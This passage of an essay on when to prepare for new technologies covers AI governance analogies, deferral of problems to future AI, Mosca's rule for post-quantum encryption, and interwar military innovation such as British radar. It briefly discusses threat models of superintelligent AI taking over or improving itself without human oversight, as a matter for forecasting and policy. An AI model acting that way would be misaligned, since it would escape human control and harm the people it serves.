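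States built nuclear weapons in secret, while private companies develop AI and sell it to the public. Nuclear inspectors can rely on a fairly clear boundary between civilian and military uses, because a power station can run without the bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium that a weapon needs. AI has no such boundary, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out. A model that can find flaws in a company's software for the company can also find them for a thief. And no event has made AI's dangers obvious to everyone, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

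Advanced computer chips, which are scarce, physical and countable, are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. But inspectors can use the same 25-kilogram limit for uranium every year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. A limit on computing power that stopped dangerous models in one year could be far too loose two years later.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an international institution to govern AI in response to a question about the comparison with the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear model raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for each sector. This objection is good for problems such as an unreliable medical tool, which a health regulator can deal with, but weaker for risks that cross borders, such as AI-assisted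 weapons, which no sector's regulator can handle alone.

### Several partial guides, or none

Makrehchi concludes that no single analogy is enough. He looks to nuclear weapons for catastrophic risk, the Industrial Revolution for work and output, and fifty years of computing for how products spread and who dominates the market. He thinks that governments can manage most uses of AI with familiar tools such as audits and liability, but that extreme risks need separate plans, including capability thresholds and international coordination.

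He also proposes five tests of whether AI is breaking the historical pattern. It would be doing so if its abilities stopped following simple trends, or if it started improving itself without human oversight. The same would be true if harm grew faster than audits could reduce it, if computing power, energy and data stopped limiting progress, or if AI overwhelmed schools, courts and labour markets within months. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Companies still spend heavily on computing power, which suggests that it still limits them. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, a step towards self-improvement, but people still direct the work.

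Makrehchi is less convincing when he says that history offers no true singularities, meaning breaks after which old institutions and methods of governing no longer work. His examples run from the invention of writing to the internet and include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between continents after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. European states did absorb it, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive. The historical record is also selective, because people can study only disasters that had survivors.

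R Street's example of a sudden change in the supply of labour is the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of England's population in the fourteenth century. The government tried to freeze wages with the Statute of Labourers in 1351 and failed, because surviving workers were scarce and could demand more. AI could have the opposite effect, making labour plentiful and weakening the kind of bargaining power that let English peasants gain after the plague.

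Some people object that all these comparisons fail, because no earlier technology could do most human tasks. Women who could not become telephone operators became typists, but that option would not have helped them if the same machine could also type. Adding more historical cases doesn't answer this objection, since in all of them people could still do many things that machines could not. The nearest precedent is the horse, which tractors replaced once they could do nearly all its work.

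Still, people can forecast parts of an unprecedented change. Franck and colleagues were right to call the bomb "something entirely new in the order of magnitude of destructive power", yet they predicted the timing of the arms race well from familiar facts, such as what foreign physicists already knew and how governments behave when they fear attack. Past cases are likewise good evidence about how long hospitals take to adopt a new tool or governments take to agree on a treaty, but much weaker evidence about whether most people will still be able to earn a living from their work.

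## When preparation can start and what can wait

Franck and his colleagues could forecast an arms race because they already knew what the bomb would do. People preparing for a new technology usually know much less. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify the effort. By the time they can see the harms, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

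Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 governments could easily have changed the design of cars and the rules for using them, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about those problems, but changing the car means changing the many other things that depend on it. Even a short wait can be expensive, as Britain found with the Great Western Railway's seven-foot track.

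### Keeping decisions easy to correct

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and it does only a little damage, which they can soon undo. Decision theorists usually give each possible outcome a probability and choose the option with the best average result. Collingridge argued that nobody can do this in a technology's early years, because nobody can even list the outcomes.

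Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers who cite Collingridge's dilemma often ignore the rest of his advice. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to be wary of dogmatic experts. He preferred many small units of production to a few huge ones that need specialised infrastructure. For example, a power company with fifty small plants can abandon a bad design far more cheaply than one with two enormous plants.

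Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy builds his main objection on this. Deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how common and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew to look for it or had the means to measure it. Croy also thinks urgency matters, and that researchers looking for a cure for AIDS could reasonably have chosen a faster path that was harder to reverse.

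Croy's own solution is to treat foresight as a matter of degree. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could predict its effects much better than people in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. Croy therefore asks only that some of the options under development be easy to correct. This seems right, and it leaves more room for preparation than the dilemma suggests. Even people who can't tell what a technology will do can often tell how long a law, a treaty or a new generation of equipment will take, because they have seen similar ones before.

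### Problems to leave for better AI

Deferral means leaving a problem for later because better tools or knowledge will be available then. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a sweeping version of it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The argument is that if people succeed in building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that does what they intend, it could solve the remaining problems for them. If they fail, it will take over and the remaining problems won't matter. Either way, the only work needed now is making the AI safe.

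MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work on some problems can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, researchers who search for drug candidates by hand today will help patients only until that AI arrives and its output far exceeds theirs. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly defer preparing for advanced nanotechnology, though they want a few people to become experts in it. They reject deferral under three conditions.

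A problem can arrive before the AI that could solve it. For example, a politician or company boss might use moderately capable AI to seize complete control of a country. More capable AI would come later, but that person would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

The chance to act can also pass early, sometimes because precedents last. Governments are now settling norms for weapons that choose their own targets, and those norms could affect how many countries build drone armies later. In other cases, preparation takes a long time. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Voters and company boards will also have chosen the people in charge some years before superintelligence arrives.

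Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise now that, if they develop superintelligence first, they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country choosing between a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and a 20 percent chance of all of it would get the same share on average, but most governments would take the guarantee, because losing everything is worse for them than winning everything is good. If a government values a share by its square root, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The history of the atomic bomb fits this, since serious negotiations began only after the United States had it. But a promise made now would have to bind a winner strong enough to break it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that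 such a deal is possible in principle.

Under the third condition, early work makes help available sooner. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. If governments changed their purchasing and security rules early, officials would have AI advice when they needed it. In a very fast transition, having it a few months sooner could matter a great deal.

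Researchers who accept this reasoning have since disagreed about how far to take it. Some expect AI to multiply the capacity for strategic thinking a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years. They would concentrate on questions that people must answer before then and postpone much of the work on governing space or on the welfare of AI systems. Others reply that the help may not come in time, because AI could become excellent at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy, or one company could keep the best models to itself.

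Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that later AI will do so much work on a question that today's work makes no difference. Today's work is then worth half as much as it would otherwise be. If the chance is 90 percent, it is worth a tenth as much. If each doubling of effort on a question brings the same benefit, it makes sense to cut the effort in the same proportion, so a question that later AI is 90 percent likely to take over still deserves a tenth of the work. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can be 90 percent sure.

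All of this concerns questions that people or machines can settle by thinking. A network for detecting new diseases also needs laboratories, trained staff and years of baseline data, and even a brilliant AI that arrived during an epidemic could not supply those at once.

### Measures that pay off in many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on forecasts of particular AI dangers. They argued this in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI would change jobs slowly, but he thought its risks were so hard to predict that governments might have to stop companies from selling some products.

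Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. These features are matters of degree, and the more of them an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. Narayanan and Kapoor regard American limits on chip exports as modest and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

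Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint about stricter controls is that they would gain little time. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a ban on releasing the best would delay their spread only by months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models and restrict free downloads, and might then do the same for the next powerful technology. They point out that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. It limited exports, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

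Narayanan and Kapoor favour spending on resilience. Governments could pay people who find and report software flaws, and help schools, hospitals and power companies test their own defences. They could also check orders for synthetic biological material and track dangerous substances. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, and whenever the attack comes. Narayanan and Kapoor point to automated programs that have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these programs, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

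Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that slow adoption does not slow attackers. Their confidence about safety depends on defenders keeping up, and they concede that the transition won't be smooth by default.

This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but not for starting late. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this. A president can sign an order in a day, while a small hospital may need years to replace its old computers. The measures Narayanan and Kapoor prefer therefore have to start earlier than the ones they oppose. These measures also need some forecasting, because a government with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend more on hospitals' computers or on checking orders for biological materials.

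In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the ability to regulate AI before they decide how much to regulate it. Companies would report on their most advanced models, the law would protect employees who disclose dangers, and regulators could update legal definitions without a new statute. Winter and Bullock assume that such capacity takes a long time to build. Their proposal is Collingridge's advice to keep options open, applied to government itself. They say the burden on companies would be negligible, which is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for compulsory testing before release. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency rules and audits, so the two sides disagree mostly about what a government should do with its new powers.

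### Mosca's rule

The switch to new encryption is the clearest case where people can work out when to start preparing. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets computers agree on a secret key over an open line and check who sent a message. Its usual forms depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could solve them. Nobody has built one that large, but a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once one exists, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later".

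The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to three numbers. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and z the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. The move is already late if:

x + y > z

In Mosca (2015), *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, the warning is that long-term secrets require an earlier move. Suppose x is 10, y is 8 and z is 12. A message sent in year 3 must stay secret until year 13, but the machine arrives in year 12. Only messages sent in the first two years are safe, so the move has to be complete by year 2. Since it takes eight years, the latest start was six years ago:

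latest start = z − x − y = 12 − 10 − 8 = −6

Even if the organisation starts today, the messages it sends under the old encryption between years 2 and 8 will be readable while they still matter. Each further year of delay will expose another year of messages.

Digital signatures, which show that a message or software update is genuine, usually don't protect a secret that has to last. A forger needs the machine on the day of the forgery, so x is 0. With the same y and z, the organisation could wait four years before starting.

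### The numbers in December 2026

NIST, the US standards agency, published its new "post-quantum" encryption standards in August 2024 and its final timetable for adopting them in October 2026. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that the most sensitive federal systems must have new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031, and that NIST will discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them under its standards after 2035.

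Estimates of z vary widely. Google and some others think a suitable machine could exist as early as 2029, while many experts expect one in the 2030s, according to the National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*. In 2015 Mosca estimated a 1 in 7 chance that a quantum computer would break some important public-key method by 2026 and an even chance by 2031, quoted in Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem*.

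The table is for secrets that must be kept for ten years, and y is the number of years left in the American timetable, counting from the end of 2026.

| Federal systems | x | y | Machine arrives at the end of 2029 (z = 3) | Machine arrives at the end of 2039 (z = 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive, keys | 10 | 4 | 11 years late | 1 year late |
| Most sensitive, signatures | 0 | 5 | 2 years late | 8 years to spare |
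| All others, keys | 10 | 9 | 16 years late | 6 years late |

Even if agencies meet every deadline, the timetable is too late for ten-year secrets under every estimate here. If the machine arrives at the end of 2029, anyone who recorded ten-year secrets sent since the end of 2019 will be able to read them, and no new encryption can change that. The timetable may leave years to spare for signatures.

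The deadlines may also be hard to meet. Past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. The federal timetable allows a little over 11 years. Suppliers must build the new methods into their products before agencies can buy those products and fit them into older systems. NIST says the deadlines "leave little margin".

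Progress has been uneven. In July 2025 about 8.6 percent of the million most popular websites supported encryption that combines old and new methods, according to Help Net Security's *What EU's PQC roadmap means on the ground* (2025). The matching certificates, which prove a site's identity, were still at an early stage. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft aim to finish by 2029, but a consultant quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* thinks several large organisations are doing more "quantum signalling" than real work. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately and had not, for example, identified all their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*.

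Britain wants large organisations to identify their vulnerable systems and draft a first plan by 2028, and the EU wants critical infrastructure to move to post-quantum encryption by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption*. A British company that plans in 2028 and finishes its most urgent work at the start of 2031 will protect all the data it must keep secret for ten years only if no quantum computer can break today's encryption before 2041.

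### A threat from an unexpected direction

On 2 December 2026 American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The National Security Agency urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to the new standards. OpenAI and Anthropic then said in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not publish their methods.

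The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that ordinary computers can attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of public-key cryptography, more easily than people had thought. He reasons, as quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), that a new quantum method would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had also advanced greatly, and nobody has mentioned such an advance. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from one of these curves, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. If Valsorda is right, z for those systems no longer depends on when anyone builds a quantum computer, and it could be much shorter than the estimates in the table.

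Governments had prepared for one threat, but a different one arrived first. The preparation was still useful because the new standards rest on different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for measures that work in many futures. But governments started the work because of a forecast about quantum computers, and without that forecast there would have been no finished standards to move to.

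The episode also shows that y is partly a choice. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Agencies with old equipment can't all do the same. The National Security Agency warns that operators may have to replace some hardware because it can't be updated after purchase. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its 2031 date for the most urgent work and advised most users to take a measured approach. AI that rewrites old software might shorten y further, which is an argument for deferring some of the work, but it can't protect messages that spies have already recorded.

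The new standards may not last forever either. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical method for attacking the mathematics behind two of them with a quantum computer. The method is no practical threat, because it beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. But it is a reason to build systems with crypto-agility, meaning that engineers can replace the encryption quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility as the real measure of readiness, ahead of faith in any one algorithm. This is close to Collingridge's idea, but it brings the kind of expense Croy described. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the National Security Agency instructs operators to buy equipment with enough memory and processing power for algorithms that nobody has chosen yet.

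### When nobody knows the date

Most protective measures have no equivalent of x, because nobody can store up today's harm and release it later. For them the rule is simpler:

latest start = arrival − lead time

Lead time is how long a measure takes from decision to working order. If a dangerous ability will arrive in 2038 and the defence takes five years to build, work has to start by 2033. In practice nobody knows the arrival date, so the latest start depends on how much risk a planner will accept.

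In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord estimates when AI will both be doubling the pace of science and be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong. His middle estimate, made in 2026, is 2038. He gives a 10 percent chance that this will happen within three years, about 20 percent within five, and 10 percent that it will take more than a century. The table applies these estimates to a measure with a lead time of five years.

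| Accepted chance of being too late | Arrival date to plan for | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2029 | 2024 |
| 1 in 5 | 2031 | 2026 |
| 1 in 2 | 2038 | 2033 |

Two people who agree on the forecast can choose start dates nine years apart, depending on how much risk of being late they accept. Planning for the middle estimate leaves an even chance of being late, while being ready in nine cases out of ten would have required starting two years ago.

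Waiting can still be right if it lowers the cost of the measure enough. Suppose the measure would prevent 100 units of harm, but only if it were ready in time, and that starting in 2033 instead of 2026 raises the chance of being late from 20 to 50 percent. The delay then adds 30 units of expected harm. Waiting makes sense only if the better tools and knowledge of 2033 would cut the cost of the measure by more than that harm is worth.

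Ord warns against two mistakes. When experts disagree, a minister may simply pick the date that suits government policy, like a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because it probably won't. Others may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord expects that to happen only once the events have begun, when there is time for only the crudest responses.

Ord advises governments to prepare for early dates somewhat more than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for an early arrival. He thinks that specialists already do this, and that they may be going further and relying on an early date. Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, so on his estimates it has a four in five chance of coming out in time. He adds that plans tied to today's leaders and companies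 will be less useful if AI takes until 2035, when others may be in charge.

A measure started too late for the early dates may still be worth building for the later ones. Ord cites the probabilities of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon. They imply a 28 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. A measure that takes six years, started now, would be ready just before the end of the next term, which would be in time in about 37 percent of cases even on his forecasts. If its builders waited four years, the figure would fall to 24 percent.

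Governments could also agree in advance on a signal for action. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. This would help prevent arguments about whether it was time to act, but it works only for measures that governments can finish between the signal and the harm. If a treaty takes five years and the harm comes two years after the signal, negotiators have to begin at least three years before the signal.

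## Armed forces between the world wars

Between 1919 and 1939 armed forces prepared for a war whose date nobody knew. The major powers all had access to aircraft, tanks and radio, and from 1939 the Second World War tested what they had done with them. The standard comparison is *Military innovation in the interwar period* (1996), a collection of essays edited by historians Williamson Murray and Allan Millett. According to its summary, the armies and navies of 1914 had been alike down to the size of their companies and the design of their battleships. After 1918 they found increasingly different answers to the same problems.

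### British air defence

Britain's air defence is the clearest case of time used well. In the summer of 1940 it let the Royal Air Force (RAF) send fighters straight towards incoming German bombers. Nobody could have built it in the weeks between the fall of France and the main German attacks. The organisation that made radar useful was more than twenty years old, although radar usually gets the credit.

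Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’* traces Britain's air defence system to 13 June 1917, when German bombers killed 162 people in London. Seven weeks later Major General E. B. Ashmore took command of all the city's guns, searchlights and fighters. He put a belt of guns to the east with fighters behind it, and improved the telephone lines between observers and his operations centre. In the early 1920s, when France was the feared enemy, planners revived his layout. They placed the fighters 35 miles inland to give pilots time to climb to 14,000 feet. The RAF tested the system regularly. In the 1931 exercises, fighters that waited on the ground for orders intercepted 83 percent of daylight raids and 46 percent of night raids.

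Faster bombers then undermined Britain's air defence plan. In 1932 the Air Staff estimated that bombers would reach central London 20 to 25 minutes after crossing the south coast, according to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*. Fighters on alert needed at least 7 minutes to take off and another 10 to climb, which left 3 to 8 minutes to find the enemy. That year Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, said that "the bomber will always get through". The RAF tried to hear bombers from further away using concrete "acoustic mirrors" up to 200 feet long, but the results were disappointing.

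The Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard, which first met on 28 January 1935. An official had already asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio researcher, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. Watson-Watt answered that it could not, but that an aircraft might reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. On 26 February a bomber flew back and forth through the beam of the radio station at Daventry while Watson-Watt's team watched a receiver six miles from the transmitter. They saw clear echoes at up to eight miles on three of the four runs.

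Later radar equipment sent out short pulses and timed the echoes. Radio waves travel about 186,000 miles a second, so a pulse takes about 0.43 thousandths of a second to reach an aircraft 40 miles away and return. A warning at that distance gave fighters 12 more minutes to meet a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour. Before the end of 1935 the government had approved five stations around the Thames Estuary, the start of a chain of about twenty.

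Tizard saw that knowing where a bomber was would not be enough, because someone still had to guide a fighter to it. In August 1936 the RAF began trials at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent, to find out how. Tizard's rule for choosing a course was simple. Suppose a fighter and a bomber are 40 miles apart, and the bomber's course makes an angle of 30 degrees with the line between them. If the fighter flies at 30 degrees to the same line, on the same side, the two courses meet at the tip of a triangle with two equal sides. Each aircraft then has this far to fly:

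40 / (2 × cos 30°) = 23 miles

That takes about seven minutes at 200 miles an hour, and a fighter at least as fast as the bomber will get there in time. If the bomber turns, the controller draws a new line. The station commander, Wing Commander Grenfell, found that a practised officer could judge the course by eye.

At first the bombers flew straight, and the fighters met them in 26 of 28 runs. The organisers then let the bombers change course, height and speed. Campbell, whose father, Sholto Douglas, arranged the trials for the Air Ministry, reports in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* that by April 1937 the controllers had brought fighters within three miles of such a bomber in 85 percent of twenty trials. The controllers had no radar and worked from known starting points and bearings on the aircraft's radio signals.

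Five radar stations were supposed to take part in an air exercise in September 1936, but only the one at Bawdsey in Suffolk was working, and nobody had tested it properly. In Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, one of the operators recalls sitting in silence in front of a blank screen while important visitors looked over his shoulder. If the RAF had waited for reliable stations before working out how to use them, it would have started that work at least a year later.

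Rehearsal also exposed problems that better radar would not have solved. Several stations could report slightly different positions for the same raid, so a group at Bawdsey developed a "filter room", where staff compared the reports and settled on one position. They tried it in an exercise in August 1937 and moved it to Fighter Command's headquarters in November 1938. DeGering's *Radar Contact* describes the next steps. Staff telephoned the filtered positions to regional operations rooms, where plotters moved markers across a large map. A group commander decided which squadrons should take off, and a local controller radioed the pilots their course and height. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* explains that the radar stations faced out to sea, so volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked the bombers by eye once they had crossed the coast. The radar chain cost about £10 million and began a continuous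 watch in April 1939.

Germany also had good radar sets in 1939, but no comparable system for directing fighters. "We had nothing of the kind," the German fighter ace Adolf Galland said of British fighter control, as quoted by DeGering. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar* similarly argues that who invented radar matters less than who made it a useful weapon. Zimmerman traces the methods for handling information to the First World War in *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007).

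The political scientists Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen disagree about who deserves credit for Britain's air defence. Posen argues that civilian ministers forced a defensive strategy on an air force that preferred bombing. Rosen replies that the RAF's own leaders had supported air defence since 1923. Alexander finds that air defence kept developing because both groups supported it. The War Cabinet put London's defences under one commander in 1917, and later cabinets approved home defence forces in 1922 and 1923, while RAF officers worked out the organisation and kept improving it. But Posen is right that ministers sometimes had to overrule the RAF's preference for bombers. In 1934 the head of the RAF still opposed adding fighters at the expense of bombers, and in late 1937 a minister's review gave fighters priority.

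Night defence lagged behind daytime defence. According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, the Biggin Hill trials convinced Tizard that ground controllers could direct fighters to mass raids by day but not to scattered bombers at night. Tizard saw the problem early and pressed for radar small enough to fit in a fighter, but it did not work well until 1941, after German bombers had spent months attacking British cities by night. Britain had too few trained researchers to do everything at once, and putting the daytime radar chain first was probably right.

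### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to plan their spending on the assumption that the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. The assumption was correct, since no such war came before 1929. But in 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the budget, persuaded the government to restart the ten years each day until ministers cancelled the rule.

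The assumption that war was ten years away became much more dangerous when planners kept renewing it, because nobody ever had to start a project that would take less than ten years. Most of the projects that mattered in 1940 took much less.

| Project | Start | Working | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane and Spitfire fighters | Specifications, 1934 | In squadrons from about 1938 | About 4 years |
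| Radar chain | Daventry test, February 1935 | Continuous watch, April 1939 | About 4 years |
| Directing fighters from the ground | Biggin Hill trials, August 1936 | Summer exercises, 1939 | About 3 years |
| Radar in night fighters | Research from early 1936 | 1941 | About 5 years |
| Stirling heavy bomber | Specification, 1936 | Early 1941 | About 5 years |

Ministers renewed the rule in June 1931, a few months before Japan invaded Manchuria, and cancelled it in 1932. The war with Germany began seven years later, which left time for every project in the table. But ministers put off most rearmament for two more years while a disarmament conference met in Geneva. If they had started every project two years later, the radar chain would not have been ready until 1941.

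The rule saved little money compared with the later rise in defence spending. In the ten years to March 1933 Britain spent an average of £23 million a year on weapons and military stores, or about £230 million altogether. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* reports that yearly spending on the services rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39. That increase of £268.6 million a year was larger than the weapons bill for the whole earlier decade.

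The rule mostly delayed the build-up of trained people and factories. In 1923 the government approved 52 squadrons for home defence, which the Air Ministry expected to have by the end of 1928. Ministers moved the date to 1936 and then to 1938, and in 1932 there were 42. The units that would operate the guns and searchlights had about a third of the men they would need in a war. Squadrons completed in 1930 would have flown biplanes that were useless by 1940, but they would also have trained pilots and mechanics and kept aircraft makers in practice. An Air Ministry spokesman later blamed the postponements for Britain's difficulty in keeping up with Germany after 1934.

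Years of saving also forced hard choices later. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor, nearly doubled the RAF's share of a rearmament plan and halved the army's. Alexander argues that this choice helped the RAF to win the air battle over Britain in 1940. But it also made France's defeat more likely, and if France had held out, Britain would not have had to fight that battle.

### The French and German armies

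The two armies drew different lessons from 1918. French generals had seen how many men machine guns and artillery could kill, and had won by advancing carefully behind heavy shelling. Under their doctrine, which they called the methodical battle, units moved from one line on the map to the next on a strict timetable, so that the artillery could keep up and commanders always knew where everyone was. Small Wars Journal notes that the French still planned to attack, contrary to common belief. They would wear the enemy down with defensive fire and then strike with overwhelming force.

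The French army experimented seriously with combining tanks, infantry and artillery, and its doctrine was logical, according to the historian Robert Doughty, cited in The Cove's *The seeds of disaster*. But the doctrine worked only if the enemy gave French commanders time to issue each set of orders. The army spent 0.15 percent of its budget on communications equipment, so it could not easily have issued orders faster. Theatrum Belli's *La problématique des chars en France 1920-1939* describes how the general staff and the war college resisted General Estienne, the founder of the French tank force, who wanted to use tanks in large groups rather than in support of infantry.

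The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or military aircraft. In December 1919 General Hans von Seeckt set up 57 committees to study the war, and several hundred officers took part. He asked them which situations nobody had expected, how well prewar ideas had worked, and which problems the war had left unsolved. *Transformation of the German Reichsheer* calls this the only thorough and systematic study of the war's tactical lessons by any major combatant.

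The army then taught the results to its officers and tried them out in field exercises. *Unleashing the Blitzkrieg* argues that German doctrine took shape in these years, before the army had modern weapons. Soldiers practised with dummy tanks made of canvas or sheet metal, some built around cars. As in the Biggin Hill rehearsal, people learned their jobs using substitutes for the equipment.

When Germany attacked France in May 1940, it had about 2,400 tanks, more than half of them light models with thin armour. France had more than 3,000. Many of the French tanks had thicker armour and better guns, but in most of them the commander also had to load and fire the gun, and many had no radio. The Germans could make decisions faster and change their plans during a battle, which explains the French defeat better than the number or quality of the tanks does.

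New ideas about tanks did not always help. Britain had some of the best-known writers on armoured warfare, and German officers read them, but Kuo (2021) argues that British tank reforms made the army worse at fighting in North Africa. He reasons that an army with too many commitments and too little money may gamble on a new weapon, cutting older forces before it knows whether the new one can do the job alone. British tanks often fought without enough infantry and artillery, and German anti-tank guns destroyed many of them. A tight budget can therefore cause reckless change as well as delay.

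### Aircraft carriers

Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, and the American, British and Japanese navies had similar chances to develop carriers. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* concludes that the British lost their lead because, unlike the Americans and Japanese, they did not adapt their command structure and doctrine.

The Royal Navy did not fully control its own aircraft. The RAF took over naval flying when it was founded in April 1918, and the navy did not get it back until 1939. For most of that time, carrier aircraft competed for money with bombers and fighters, which the RAF thought more important. Naval officers who wanted to reach high command had little reason to specialise in flying.

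The US Navy kept its aircraft, and its officers began to include them in war games at the Naval War College soon after the First World War, before the navy had a carrier. The games suggested that an attack's success depended on how many aircraft a carrier could launch at once. In 1925 Captain Joseph Reeves, who had studied at the college, took command of the aircraft on the *Langley*, a small carrier converted from a coal ship. The ship was operating about 14 aircraft. Reeves drilled the crew to land planes quickly and park them on deck, and within a few years it could operate about 40. In a 1929 exercise, the much larger *Saratoga* left the main fleet and surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal with a mock attack.

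Congress helped in 1926 by reserving the command of carriers for officers trained in aviation. Ambitious officers could now learn to fly without giving up hope of promotion, and some senior ones took flying courses in middle age.

The two navies did differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Twenty-one British biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action in Taranto harbour in November 1940. At the time, many American admirals still expected battleships to decide a war. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 damaged or sank all eight battleships there but missed the carriers, which were at sea, so the US Navy had to rely on carriers sooner than it had planned.

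### Study, trials and promotion

The most useful preparation in these cases was fairly cheap. Germany's committees needed little more than officers' time, the Biggin Hill trials used existing aircraft, and the American war games used models on a floor. The low cost matters because governments rarely spend heavily on a threat they think is distant. Britain could not have afforded a full air defence in 1925, but it could keep the people who understood air defence working on the problem.

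Murray, whose papers cover 1920 to 1939 and the years before 1914, links peacetime innovation to serious study and "rigorous and honest experimentation". A trial is honest if it can produce an unwelcome result. The Biggin Hill trials met this standard because the organisers made the bombers harder to catch each time the controllers improved, and the results exposed the defence's weakness at night. Study has to be honest in the same way. Small Wars Journal reports that Britain did not closely examine its lessons from the First World War until 1932. That is a fair criticism of the army, though the air defence planners had been building on Ashmore's work for ten years by then.

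People also need something to gain from learning new skills. The American law on carrier command gave officers a reason to learn aviation. In Britain, a warrant officer who had run an operations room since at least 1931 worked with scientists on how to use radar reports. Three typists learned to read radar screens at Bawdsey and did so well that women later filled many radar operator posts. Campbell's account includes a judgement that the Biggin Hill trials succeeded partly because senior commanders left them alone.

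### Hindsight, luck and judgement

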